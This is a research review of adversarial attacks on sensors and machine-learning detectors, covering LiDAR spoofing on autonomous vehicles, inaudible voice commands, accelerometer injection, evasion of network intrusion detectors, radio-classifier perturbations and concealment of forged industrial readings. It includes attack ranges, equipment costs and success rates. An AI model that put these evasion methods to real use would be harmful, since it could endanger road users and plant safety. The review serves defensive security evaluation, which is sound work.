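That assumption soon failed when Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the optics and timing of the attack equipment. They injected 6,523 points into a VLP-16 across 83 degrees at 2 metres indoors, and 6,514 at 10 metres outdoors. They could draw recognisable cars and people, with errors of about 10 centimetres within a frame and a shift of about 35 centimetres between frames. These are enough points for a complete car, so an attacker no longer needs a detector that accepts sparse patterns. They argue that this capability also undermines defences such as CARLO, though they infer this from what the laser can do and not from a test of CARLO.

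They found that earlier studies had also been too optimistic in assuming that the attacker could draw a chosen pattern. Nearly all of those studies had used the VLP-16, the only one of the seven sensors in the table on which this was possible.

| Sensor | Relevant feature | Points injected | Chosen pattern possible? | Points removed by rapid pulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Predictable timing | 6,523 | Yes | 5,358 |
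| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No | 8,778 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No | about 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing, unusual wavelength | 28 | No | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | No | 113 |

An attacker can inject many false points into a sensor without controlling where they appear. On the VLP-32c, one attack pulse affects both simultaneous measurements, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. On the newer sensors, the injected points are scattered.

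Random pulse timing was meant to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, but it also prevents an attacker from predicting the next pulse. It scatters false points with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres on the Helios and 33 metres on the OS1-32. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues simulated the effect in 15 scenes, counting an attempt as successful if any detection overlapped the intended position. Without random timing, attempts to inject a fake car succeeded 80–100% of the time on five detector designs. With random timing, the rate fell to 16–34%, averaged over the timing patterns of five sensors.

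The detector's training data could remove this protection. The PointPillars detector averaged 10% in the version supplied with Apollo and 100% in a version trained on the nuScenes driving dataset. The nuScenes version recognised a car from as few as 10 points, which made it harder to blind but very easy to deceive with false points.

The XT32 appears to use a pulse fingerprint, sending two pulses per measurement and accepting only an echo with the right gap between them. A few false pulses still match by chance. In the simulations, a fingerprint of this strength reduced the success of appearing attacks by only 3% on average, because about 100 false points were often enough to suggest a car. It worked much better against hiding attacks, because a real car that loses 100 points is still mostly visible.

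Longer fingerprints would let fewer false pulses through, but eye-safety rules limit the laser's total power. If a sensor splits the same power among N pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of what it was with one pulse, so using four pulses would halve it. Random timing doesn't reduce range in this way, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks on five commercial LiDARs that use electromagnetic interference instead of lasers. The interference acts on the sensors' electronics and needs no precise aim. The attack injected more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16 and could hide an object from 5 metres away. It also switched off two models, which a car could detect more easily than a plausible false scene. The paper describes the 16,000 points as more than five times the best laser result, but it uses a laser figure below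 3,000 rather than the 6,523 that Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured.

### Making real objects disappear

*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) described an early hiding attack, which assumed that an attacker could move up to 200 points out of the box around an object. *You Can't See Me* (2022) introduced a more general method that moves the points so close to the sensor that the LiDAR's filter discards them as unreliable. This method removed about 4,000 points from a VLP-16 but requires predictable timing.

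Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues avoided this requirement by firing pulses at the sensor more often than it takes measurements. The points then land at random distances, and the object's shape disappears. In a physical test, five real cars went undetected for over 10 seconds. In a driving simulator, the attack made a simulated car hit a parked one in all ten trials with three of four sensors, provided the attack began at least 18 metres away. With the fourth sensor, the XT32, there were no collisions.

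The XT32's fingerprint had looked strong partly because the first attack was not designed around how it worked. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) overcame it with an adaptive attack that concentrated the pulses on the moments when the sensor scanned the target object. The laser could cool between these moments and fire much faster during them. In a 20-by-16-degree area, the attack removed 96% of the XT32's points and all of those from another fingerprinted sensor, the Hesai AT128. Outdoors, it hid a stationary car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98% of cases over 15 seconds.

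### Attacks on a car at 60 kilometres per hour

Before the work of Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, no physical LiDAR attack had targeted a vehicle moving towards the equipment at more than 5 kilometres per hour. The main difficulty is aiming. At 100 metres, an error of one degree puts the beam about 1.7 metres off target. The camera-based tracking used in earlier work found a LiDAR reliably at 5 metres but not at all at 10. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tracked the infrared light that a LiDAR has to emit, and could aim from 110 metres. Their equipment cost about $2,300, plus $11,400 for laboratory instruments and a laptop, though they note that cheaper instruments could replace the most expensive one.

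A person drove the test car along a private road towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car needs about 20 metres to stop once it starts braking. The table compares how often the detector missed the pedestrian with and without the attack. The miss rates without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates, which the study gives as a single set for all speeds.

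| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon result is strong but comes from a small sample. Between 20 and 40 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never with it. If the sensor produced ten frames per second, four runs at this speed would give only about 24 frames in each 10-metre band, and 96% would mean the detector found the pedestrian in one of them.

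On the AT128, the attack clearly worked beyond 50 metres. At 20 to 30 metres it had no measurable effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. That miss rate makes the short-range figures nearly useless for judging either the attack or the fingerprint. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop at short range to their equipment sometimes failing to register the LiDAR's pulses, which may be right but would not explain the misses without an attack.

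They also injected a false wall in front of a car fitted with a VLP-32c and travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. The sensor accepted an average of 1,016 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, and 410 in the last 10 metres. In stationary tests two years earlier, the same model had accepted 9,711. The two tests used different equipment and different false shapes, so motion may not account for the whole difference, but the stationary figure evidently does not reliably predict what an attacker can do to a moving car.

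Only the slowest tests used a self-driving vehicle. Without an attack, a small vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR and the open-source Autoware software stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under a hiding attack, it hit the inflatable car at up to 5 kilometres per hour. It also stopped for a false wall when travelling at up to 15 kilometres per hour. The software found objects by grouping nearby points with a fixed rule rather than using a neural network, so these results are evidence about the sensor and the vehicle, not about a trained classifier. The attack equipment relied on a flat, straight road and a known LiDAR height.

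### When a simulation gives the attacker too much

Vehicles also use LiDAR to locate themselves, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) attacked this process, and its results show how much a simulated attack can differ from a real one.

They first look for places where scan matching is fragile. On a road between two long, smooth walls, for example, the walls fix the vehicle's sideways position but say little about how far along the road it is. A single doorway may supply most of that information. For each point p in a scan, the method calculates

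importance(p) = |u · v_p|

where u is the direction in which the whole scan constrains the position and orientation least, and v_p is the direction that p constrains most. Both have length 1, so the importance is highest when the two directions coincide. A place is vulnerable if many important points lie within the roughly 80 degrees that one attacking device can affect. In simulation, choosing the device's location this way produced average position errors of 14.1 metres for hiding attacks and 11.0 metres for false walls. Random locations produced 1.1 and 0.7 metres.

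Nagata and colleagues then attacked a ground vehicle carrying a VLP-32c lidar from up to 50 metres away. The table shows the error in the position estimated by three widely used localisation programs.

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injecting a wall | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's main claim of at least 4.2 metres on all three programs is true only for removal. That distance is more than a typical lane width, but even 2.8 metres would be dangerous, since a car on a local road needs to drift only 0.29 metres to touch the lane line. However, the vehicle relied on LiDAR alone, and the researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which excluded distant landmarks that might have helped. They suggest checking the position against an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, but did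 not test this.

The order of the two attacks also reversed between the simulation and the real vehicle, so someone relying only on the simulation would have defended against the wrong one first. At the most vulnerable places in the simulation, an injected wall gave KISS-ICP an average error of 16.7 metres, compared with 8.8 metres for removal. On the real vehicle, removal caused about the same error as in simulation (8.4 metres), but injection caused less than a third of its simulated error (4.8 metres). Injection was probably weaker because the simulated attacker could draw a wall across 80 degrees, while the real equipment could reach only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers.

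Unrealistic assumptions can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that an earlier simulation had moved false points up and sideways at random, which is physically impossible with LiDAR. The random movement overestimated the attacker's errors and generally lowered the success rate.

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for detectors under LiDAR attack, takes its attack limits from published hardware tests. It allows 100 to 200 injected points for early devices and up to 1,000 for recent ones, and it models how an attack builds up over successive frames. Its removal rates come from measurements by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues at different attack widths on stationary sensors, so a detector's score on removal attacks may be too pessimistic for a car at speed.

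### Light in the camera lens

When a bright light shines into a camera, some of the light reflects between the glass surfaces of the lens and forms a faint "ghost" elsewhere in the picture. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector to turn these reflections into adversarial patterns. The ghost can appear in a different part of the picture from the projector, so the attacker does not have to stand beside the targeted object.

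The optics limit the attack. Reflections add light but cannot darken a chosen spot, and the ghost is blurred and distorted. A very bright source makes the camera reduce its exposure, which darkens the real scene. Man, Li and Gerdes included these effects in the optimisation, much as designers of printed patches account for changes in angle and distance. They tested three cameras indoors and outdoors. Success rates depended on the distance between projector and camera, and reached 100% in the best conditions.

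*Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack that shines an infrared laser onto a road sign. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it. The attack's success rate was 100% indoors and at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle. An infrared filter effectively counters this attack but would not stop GhostImage, which can use visible light.

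### Commands that people cannot hear

A microphone converts air pressure into voltage, and its circuits should do so in proportion. In practice, the output also contains a small part proportional to the square of the input. Suppose that an attacker uses a voice command m(t) to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, so that the input is (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft). Squaring this gives

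½ + m(t) + ½m(t)² + ultrasonic terms

The command m(t) reappears inside the microphone, although nobody in the room could hear it. A filter that removes ultrasound after this point does not remove the command, which is now at ordinary speech frequencies.

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) showed that inaudible ultrasonic commands worked on assistants including Siri and Alexa. Range was the main limit, because a louder ultrasonic speaker starts to produce audible sound. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) put the previous limit for an Amazon Echo at about 5 feet and extended it to 25 feet. They also proposed a software defence that looks for traces of the distortion in the recording, such as those from the squared term.

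Laser light can reach much farther. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) found that some microphones respond to a laser of varying brightness as if it were sound, which allowed commands to be injected from up to 110 metres away. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone's opening, but the beam can pass through a window. An opaque cover over the opening would help, as would comparing the signals from several microphones in the same device, because real speech reaches all of them while a single narrow beam reaches only one.

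In both attacks, the speech model may transcribe the command perfectly. A high robust accuracy on altered recordings would therefore offer no protection.

### Sound that looks like movement

The accelerometer in a phone or fitness tracker contains a tiny mass on springs, and its electronics measure how far the mass moves. Sound at the resonant frequency of the springs can shake the mass while the device lies still. The readings should alternate between positive and negative and average to zero, but the sensor takes them only at intervals. If the mass vibrates 5,000 times per second and the sensor samples it 1,000 times per second, every sample measures the mass at the same point in its cycle, and the software receives a false reading of constant acceleration.

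*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Sound could bias the output of 75% of them, and the researchers could control the output of 65%. They used a $5 speaker to make a Fitbit count steps that nobody had taken. The attacker has to match the sensor's resonant frequency and get enough sound through the device's case.

Trippel, Weisse and colleagues proposed two defences that need only software. One samples at random moments, so that the vibration looks like noise rather than steady movement. Random pulse timing scatters false LiDAR points for much the same reason. The other defence takes two samples half a vibration period apart and averages them. The false parts are equal and opposite, so they cancel out, while real movement is much slower and barely changes between the two samples.

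## Network traffic, radio signals and plant measurements

A sensor's physics limits the false signals an attacker can send into it. For network traffic, radio transmissions and plant measurements, the limits come from protocols, arithmetic and industrial processes. A test on such data is realistic only if the device, protocol or process could have produced the altered record and the record still serves the attacker's purpose.

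Attacks on images are usually limited to a small numerical change to each value, but this limit does not guarantee that altered network traffic is still valid. Pixels can vary independently, so an image with slightly altered pixels is still a possible image. Many traffic features cannot be changed this freely. For example, internet packets carry the number 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, the two main transport protocols, and an attack that changes 6 to 6.3 produces a value that matches no protocol. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the change does not need to be too small to notice, because no human looks at the data. Researchers still use the image limit for traffic. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) attacks a detector trained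 on traffic from 105 connected devices, and its threat model limits only the overall size of the change.

A "small" change is hard to interpret when one column holds bytes and another holds seconds. Researchers usually rescale the features so that one limit on the size of a change can apply to all of them. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) calculates that a limit of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature, in its original units, by about 1.9. The factor is below 1.4 for a quarter of the features and above 2.8 for another quarter. The same limit can be too loose for a feature that the attacker barely controls and too tight for the pause between two packets, which an attacker can often make ten times longer.

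### One flow record

Network intrusion detectors look for malicious traffic, usually by classifying one flow at a time. A flow is the set of packets that belong to one connection, which software summarises as a row of features. Suppose a malicious flow contains ten packets, and an attacker finds that the flow would look harmless to the detector if its mean packet size were 650 bytes.

| Feature | Original flow | Only the mean edited | 150 bytes added to each packet |
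|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,500 |
| Mean packet size | 500 | 650 | 650 |
| Smallest packet | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Largest packet | 900 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Duration | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,500 | 3,250 |

The edited record is impossible, because ten packets with a mean of 650 bytes contain 6,500 bytes, not 5,000. The attacker could produce real traffic with a mean of 650 by padding the packets, but this also changes four other features, and the detector may be just as likely to flag the new combination as the old one. Sending the same 5,000 bytes in fewer packets cannot give a mean of exactly 650, since eight packets give 625 and seven give about 714. The attack must also still work after padding. If the packets contain password guesses, for instance, the server has to accept them as login attempts.

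*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes the same dependence between packet counts and bytes per packet, and concludes that perturbations that break it produce records no real flow could generate. The five attacks it tests do not enforce this dependence.

### Discarding invalid records or searching among valid ones

Grini and colleagues measured how often standard attacks break such rules. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 benchmark, and ran seven attacks on its malicious records. A filter then rejected records with impossible categories, such as a flow that is both TCP and UDP or one that combines TCP with a service that doesn't use it. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. The Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest share of invalid examples because it looks for the smallest change that fools the network.

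The 80.3% could be too low or too high. The printed filter checks categories and yes-or-no features but not arithmetic, so it would miss a record like the one in the middle column above. On the other hand, the text describes rounding these features to the nearest whole number, while the printed algorithm "casts" them to integers, which in many programming languages turns 0.95 into 0. If the filter did this, it would have rejected some records only because an attack had moved the value for "TCP" slightly below 1.

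Grini and colleagues also tested the examples on seven other classifiers before and after filtering, and filtering made the attacks much weaker in nearly every case. Zaro got a very different result on a version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of recorded traffic, that had corrected labels. Zaro checked eight arithmetic rules, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration, and 74% to 93% of the perturbed flows broke them, depending on the attack and its limit. But when Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step of the search, the attacks remained about as strong as before.

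| Study | Classifier | Attack | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grini and colleagues | Support vector machine | PGD | 53.80% | 1.70% |
| Grini and colleagues | Random forest | PGD | 48.03% | 4.27% |
| Grini and colleagues | Random forest | Carlini-Wagner | 39.20% | 31.39% |
| Grini and colleagues | Convolutional network | PGD | 54.38% | 0.16% |
| Grini and colleagues | Nearest neighbours | JSMA | 35.39% | 44.13% |
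| Zaro | Random forest | SimBA | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Zaro | XGBoost | SimBA | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Zaro | Convolutional network | SimBA | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Zaro | FT-Transformer | SimBA | 33.3% | 34.4% |

(Grini and colleagues report "severity", apparently the share of examples that fool the classifier. Zaro's figures are the share of malicious flows missed at the largest limit, 0.5, when the detector wrongly flags about 1% of harmless flows. JSMA changes only a few features. SimBA changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the detector's suspicion. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and an FT-Transformer is a neural network for tables.)

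The studies use different data, but their results probably conflict mainly because they apply the rules at different stages. Grini and colleagues ran attacks without constraints and then discarded the records that broke the rules. An unconstrained attack will mostly produce impossible records, so the remaining ones are a poor sample of what a better attacker could find. Zaro's search started each new step from a consistent record. Grini and colleagues also found that filtering had the least effect on Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, which fits this explanation because both attacks tend to leave most of a record unchanged.

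Some of the filtered results may reflect the classifiers' ordinary errors on the records that survived filtering, rather than the effect of an attack. DeepFool, PGD and BIM (an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method) all have the same severity after filtering: 1.70% on the support vector machine, 2.35% on a decision tree and 4.27% on the random forest. Three different attacks are unlikely to agree this closely on every model.

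Grini and colleagues conclude that ignoring constraints overstates the danger of attacks on real networks. They are right about the individual adversarial examples, most of which nobody could send. But a detector may still be vulnerable to attacks that satisfy the constraints, and a tester who wants to find out should build the constraints into the search for adversarial examples.

### Traffic that still does harm

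A traffic record can be mathematically valid but useless to the attacker. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, use the gaps between packets as an example. In a valid flow, the shortest gap cannot be longer than the longest gap. But some denial-of-service attacks work by overloading a server with rapid requests. If the attacker lengthens the shortest gap too much, the flow is still valid but the server copes with it easily, so a detector that labels it harmless is correct.

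The attack method A2PM learns from recorded traffic which values and combinations of values occur in each type of attack, and keeps its changes within those patterns. It uses only the detector's predicted labels and gets up to 30 attempts per flow. Its developers tested four tree-based detectors on two sets of traffic from connected devices, IoT-23 and Bot-IoT. When the task was only to separate malicious from harmless traffic, all four detected over 99% of the unmodified malicious flows in IoT-23. Under attack, XGBoost had the lowest detection rate, 68.35%. On Bot-IoT, one detector's rate fell to 26.04%.

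Learned ranges only approximate what an attacker can do. A mean packet size of 650 bytes may be common in a type of attack but inconsistent with the totals in a particular flow. The ranges can also be too narrow, because an attack that works may use timing that nobody has recorded. Vitorino and colleagues did not run the same attack without constraints, so their results show that constrained attacks can be strong but not how much the constraints weaken them.

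Vitorino and colleagues also trained each detector on one altered copy of every malicious flow, which restored most of the lost accuracy. One retrained model, an isolation forest, kept its score of 99.98% on IoT-23 throughout the attack. But they calculated accuracy without the harmless flows, so a detector that labelled all traffic malicious would score 100%. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) likewise objects to tests that contain only attacks, because they cannot measure false alarms. Zaro avoids the problem by setting every detector to the same false-alarm rate. The copies used for retraining also came from A2PM, so the retrained detectors had been trained on a mild form of the attack used to test them.

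Researchers disagree on which features an attacker can change. Wang, Ko and colleagues list flow duration among the attributes that must stay fixed for the attack to work, while Zaro includes it among the 42 of 82 features that the attacker controls. The stress test allows changes to 23 of 29 features in another dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, but its constraints still do not guarantee a flow that an attacker could produce. The right list depends on the attack. Someone who exhausts a server by holding connections open needs long flows, but someone scanning for open ports can vary the duration freely.

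### Which detectors hold up?

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) recommends neural networks over random forests, but Zaro's results suggest the opposite. Raj and colleagues used ACI-IoT-2023, a collection of about 1.2 million flows from connected devices. Their random forest classified 99.98% of unmodified flows correctly. Under the fast gradient sign method at a limit of 0.01, the smallest they tried, its accuracy fell to 26.8%, compared with 95.5% for a neural network. In Zaro's tests, the random forest still detected 99.8% of malicious flows at a limit of 0.5, while the convolutional network detected 18.7%.

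Zaro also used an exact search, which can prove that no evasion exists within the perturbation set. This set allowed changes only to the 42 features and kept each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. For a limit of 0.2, the search proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows could not evade the random forest, so a weak attack does not explain Zaro's result. Zaro suggests, but does not test, that the trees rely heavily on features outside the attacker's control, such as the server's replies.

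The choice of features may explain the collapse in Raj and colleagues' study. They gave their models each flow's identifier, port numbers and timestamp, and let the adversarial attack change these fields. Zaro removed such fields because they can reveal the correct label. A forest can identify the recorded attacks from the timestamp if each took place at a particular time. If the flows were spread evenly over five days, a change of 0.01 in the rescaled timestamp would move a flow by about 21 minutes, perhaps into a period of harmless traffic. A detector that relied on the timestamp would also miss the same attack if someone ran it 21 minutes later. Neither study tested this explanation, but the forest's accuracy under attack is consistent with a sudden switch to labelling nearly every flow harmless. It was almost exactly 26.9%, the share of harmless flows in the test data.

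Raj and colleagues state that their attacks produce broken packets, but argue that the results still measure the models' robustness. That is reasonable for a theoretical comparison of models. However, the results only weakly support their recommendation to deploy neural networks, because the ranking might reverse once the attacker loses access to the timestamp.

Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, used the IoTID20 dataset to test five models that keep learning as new traffic arrives. With adversarial training, the models kept 93.3% to 98.5% accuracy even when the attacker's budget allowed changing every feature. But the search moved one feature at a time by a fifth of its range and kept the change only if it caused an error by itself, so it never combined two changes, however large the budget.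 The models had also already trained on the test records. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and attribute the stable accuracy at higher budgets to the limited search.

Even a reliable measure of robustness is a poor guide to how well a detector will handle new kinds of attack. Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, and then tested it on that family. The random forest detected an average of 76.2% of the unfamiliar attacks, XGBoost 40.2%, the convolutional network 25.8% and the FT-Transformer 22.8%. All four had detected more than 90% of altered familiar attacks at limits up to 0.2. Results varied greatly between training runs. The FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of unfamiliar botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four, though each run had only 221 such flows. An intruder may find it much easier to use an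 unfamiliar attack than to disguise a known one.

### From tables to packets

Most of these studies edited tables of features, and nobody sent the altered traffic. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defends this practice, arguing that a test on features already covers attacks on real traffic because any change to real packets eventually becomes a change to the features.

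If a detector is correct for every point in a set of feature changes, it is also correct for real traffic that lands in that set. Zaro's exact search supports this kind of conclusion. But a successful attack on the feature table may not correspond to any real packets, and real packets may produce changes outside the set.

Converting adversarial traffic into actual packets can weaken an attack considerably. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that perturbations from the PANDA family of attacks lost effect when the researchers saved the traffic as packet files and read it back in. The researchers treat this as a limit on the present attack and warn that later ones may survive the conversion.

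In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) start from packets instead. Many industrial detectors divide time into windows, here two seconds long, and calculate features for the packets in each. An attacker can change a packet's sending time to move it into the next or previous window. For each packet, the method calculates the distance to the nearest window boundary and moves the packet across if the flow's normal variation in timing allows it. The packet's contents stay the same, and the software recalculates all the features from the shifted packets, so a contradiction like the one in the flow record cannot arise. The attacker does not query the detector, so the method suits targets that give outsiders no feedback.

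The table shows the success rate when the method could shift packets by up to one second. Each attempt starts with a window that the detector had correctly flagged, and succeeds if the detector no longer flags it.

| Dataset | Type of malicious traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT | Distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ToN-IoT | Backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
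| ToN-IoT | Ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| CIC IIoT 2025 | Malware | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| CIC IIoT 2025 | Reconnaissance | 5.7% | 61.4% | 7.0% |
| CIC IIoT 2025 | Distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |

The two kinds of denial-of-service traffic give opposite results because they differ in form. In the CIC data, the attacker sends a few packets at a time to keep many connections open, so moving one or two packets can change a window completely or empty it. Ennaji and colleagues count an emptied window as a success, although its packets are now in a neighbouring window where the detector may still flag them. So they also calculate a success rate for only the windows that still contain packets, which better indicates whether the attacker escapes detection.

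This is a digital test, since the researchers changed timestamps in recordings and did not resend the packets. They state that packets keep their order within a flow, but the procedure as printed does not ensure this, because it can move one packet from just before a boundary to just after it and another the opposite way. A live test would show whether the connection tolerates the timing changes and how the other computer's replies shift.

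### Radio signals

Some radio receivers use a classifier to identify a signal's modulation, which is how the transmitter varies a radio wave to carry data. An attacker with another transmitter can add a perturbation to the signal on its way to the receiver. Wang, Ko and colleagues left wireless attacks out of their survey because radio data travel in a distinctive way.

For a simple channel, the receiver gets

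r = h_s · s + h_a · δ + n

where s is the original signal, δ the attacker's perturbation and n the noise. The complex numbers h_s and h_a describe how each path weakens its signal and rotates its phase, the position of the wave in its cycle.

A numerical limit makes more sense here than for flow records, because a transmitter has limited power and a strong perturbation would stop the receiver from decoding the signal. Engineers express the limit in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power:

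perturbation-to-signal ratio = perturbation-to-noise ratio − signal-to-noise ratio

If a signal has ten times the power of the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB. In this case, a perturbation with the same power as the noise has a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 0 dB and a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB, which means it has a tenth of the signal's power. Researchers also have to state where they measure the power. If the perturbation loses 20 dB on its way to the receiver, the attacker must transmit it at 100 times the power intended at the receiver.

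More power does not help if the perturbation arrives with the wrong phase. Suppose the classifier is linear and the attacker has calculated the best perturbation without considering the channel. The perturbation's effect on the classifier's score is the intended effect multiplied by |h_a| · cos θ, where |h_a| is the channel gain and θ is the phase rotation. At 90 degrees the perturbation has no effect, and at 180 degrees it moves the score in the opposite direction, which helps the classifier. Attacks on deep networks, which are not linear, have the same problem if the network depends on the phase of the received samples.

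Poor synchronisation causes similar problems. A perturbation computed offline for a particular stretch of signal has to line up with it sample by sample. At a million samples per second, a delay of eight microseconds shifts the perturbation by eight samples. The attacker's transmitter also has to match the original transmitter's frequency. If the classifier reads 128 samples at a time, a mismatch of 4 kilohertz rotates the perturbation by about half a turn between the first sample and the last, so the effects of its two ends tend to cancel. On a 2.4-gigahertz carrier, that mismatch is less than two parts per million, and inexpensive radio hardware is often less accurate than that.

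In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, Kim and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier attacks would not work in realistic conditions because they ignored the channel between attacker and receiver. A companion paper, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), found that such attacks failed when the test included the channel. Attacks designed for a receiver's channel succeeded, but only against that receiver. To fool several receivers at once, the attacker had to compute one perturbation that worked across all their channels.

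Despite the title, the channel in the first of these papers is a mathematical model. It includes losses from distance and obstacles, and fading, in which copies of a signal that arrive by different paths strengthen or cancel each other. These results are strong evidence that ignoring the channel makes a test unrealistic, but weaker evidence that an attacker could succeed in a real building. The attacker would first have to learn the channel to someone else's receiver and use that knowledge before the channel changed.

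*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) simulated a noisy channel before its over-the-air analysis by adding random noise to signals that had already been perturbed. Universal perturbations, which use the same pattern for any signal, lost all effect as the noise increased. A PGD attack, computed separately for each input, still worked in strong noise (0 dB on the paper's scale of noise relative to the perturbation).

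An attacker can use a universal pattern without knowing what the other transmitter is about to send, but noise can make it ineffective. A pattern made for one signal resists noise better, but the attacker has to know the signal in advance and transmit at the right moment. A fair test over the air would therefore start the perturbation at random times, use separate oscillators for the two transmitters and include pure noise of equal power as a control. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks* also proposes a defence that trains the classifier with added noise and can certify its resistance. Other researchers have designed compact radio models for robustness.

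### Plant measurements

In a factory or water plant, an anomaly detector can look at the physical readings instead of the network traffic. It learns from recordings of normal operation how the readings depend on each other. Some detectors predict the next readings from recent ones. Others use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. In both cases the detector compares each actual reading x_i with its own estimate x̂_i, for example with

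error = (1/n) · Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

where n is the number of readings. It raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold. The model has only learned normal operation, so it should predict or reconstruct abnormal readings badly.

An intruder who is damaging the plant can try to hide the attack by forging sensor readings. A simple method, the replay attack, sends the detector readings recorded on a normal day. This works perfectly if the attacker controls every sensor, but replaying readings from only some of them can make the attack easier to detect.

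Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres. On a normal day, 1.2 cubic metres of water flow in per hour and 0.6 flow out, so the level rises by 0.3 metres per hour. An attacker raises the inflow to 3.0 cubic metres per hour, and the level rises by 1.2 metres per hour. If the attacker can forge only the level reading and replays the normal day, the detector receives a high inflow together with a slow rise. The unforged flow readings imply that after an hour the level should be 0.9 metres higher than the forged reading. The forgery has therefore turned a set of readings that was unusual but consistent into one that is physically impossible for the tank.

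Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) found in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that replay attacks performed badly, and increased the number of alarms, when the attacker could manipulate less than 95% of the features. In a plant with 50 readings, the attacker would have to manipulate at least 48 to reach that threshold. Researchers had commonly assumed that replay was a very strong attack, but this is true only if the attacker controls almost all of the plant's instruments.

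The researchers then designed two attacks for an intruder who controls only some of the sensors. These attacks learn how the plant's readings constrain each other and forge values that fit the genuine readings. For the tank, the intruder could forge both the flow and level readings so that they agree, or report a level between the true one and the normal one. The intruder gives up some concealment on each sensor to keep the total error below the threshold.

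The black-box attacks also transferred between detectors, with the same approach working against autoencoders, convolutional networks and LSTMs, which are neural networks for sequences. This is plausible because all the detectors have to learn the same physical relationships. An attacker who learns them from the plant's data does not need to know which detector is in use, so changing the type of neural network is unlikely to be much of a defence.

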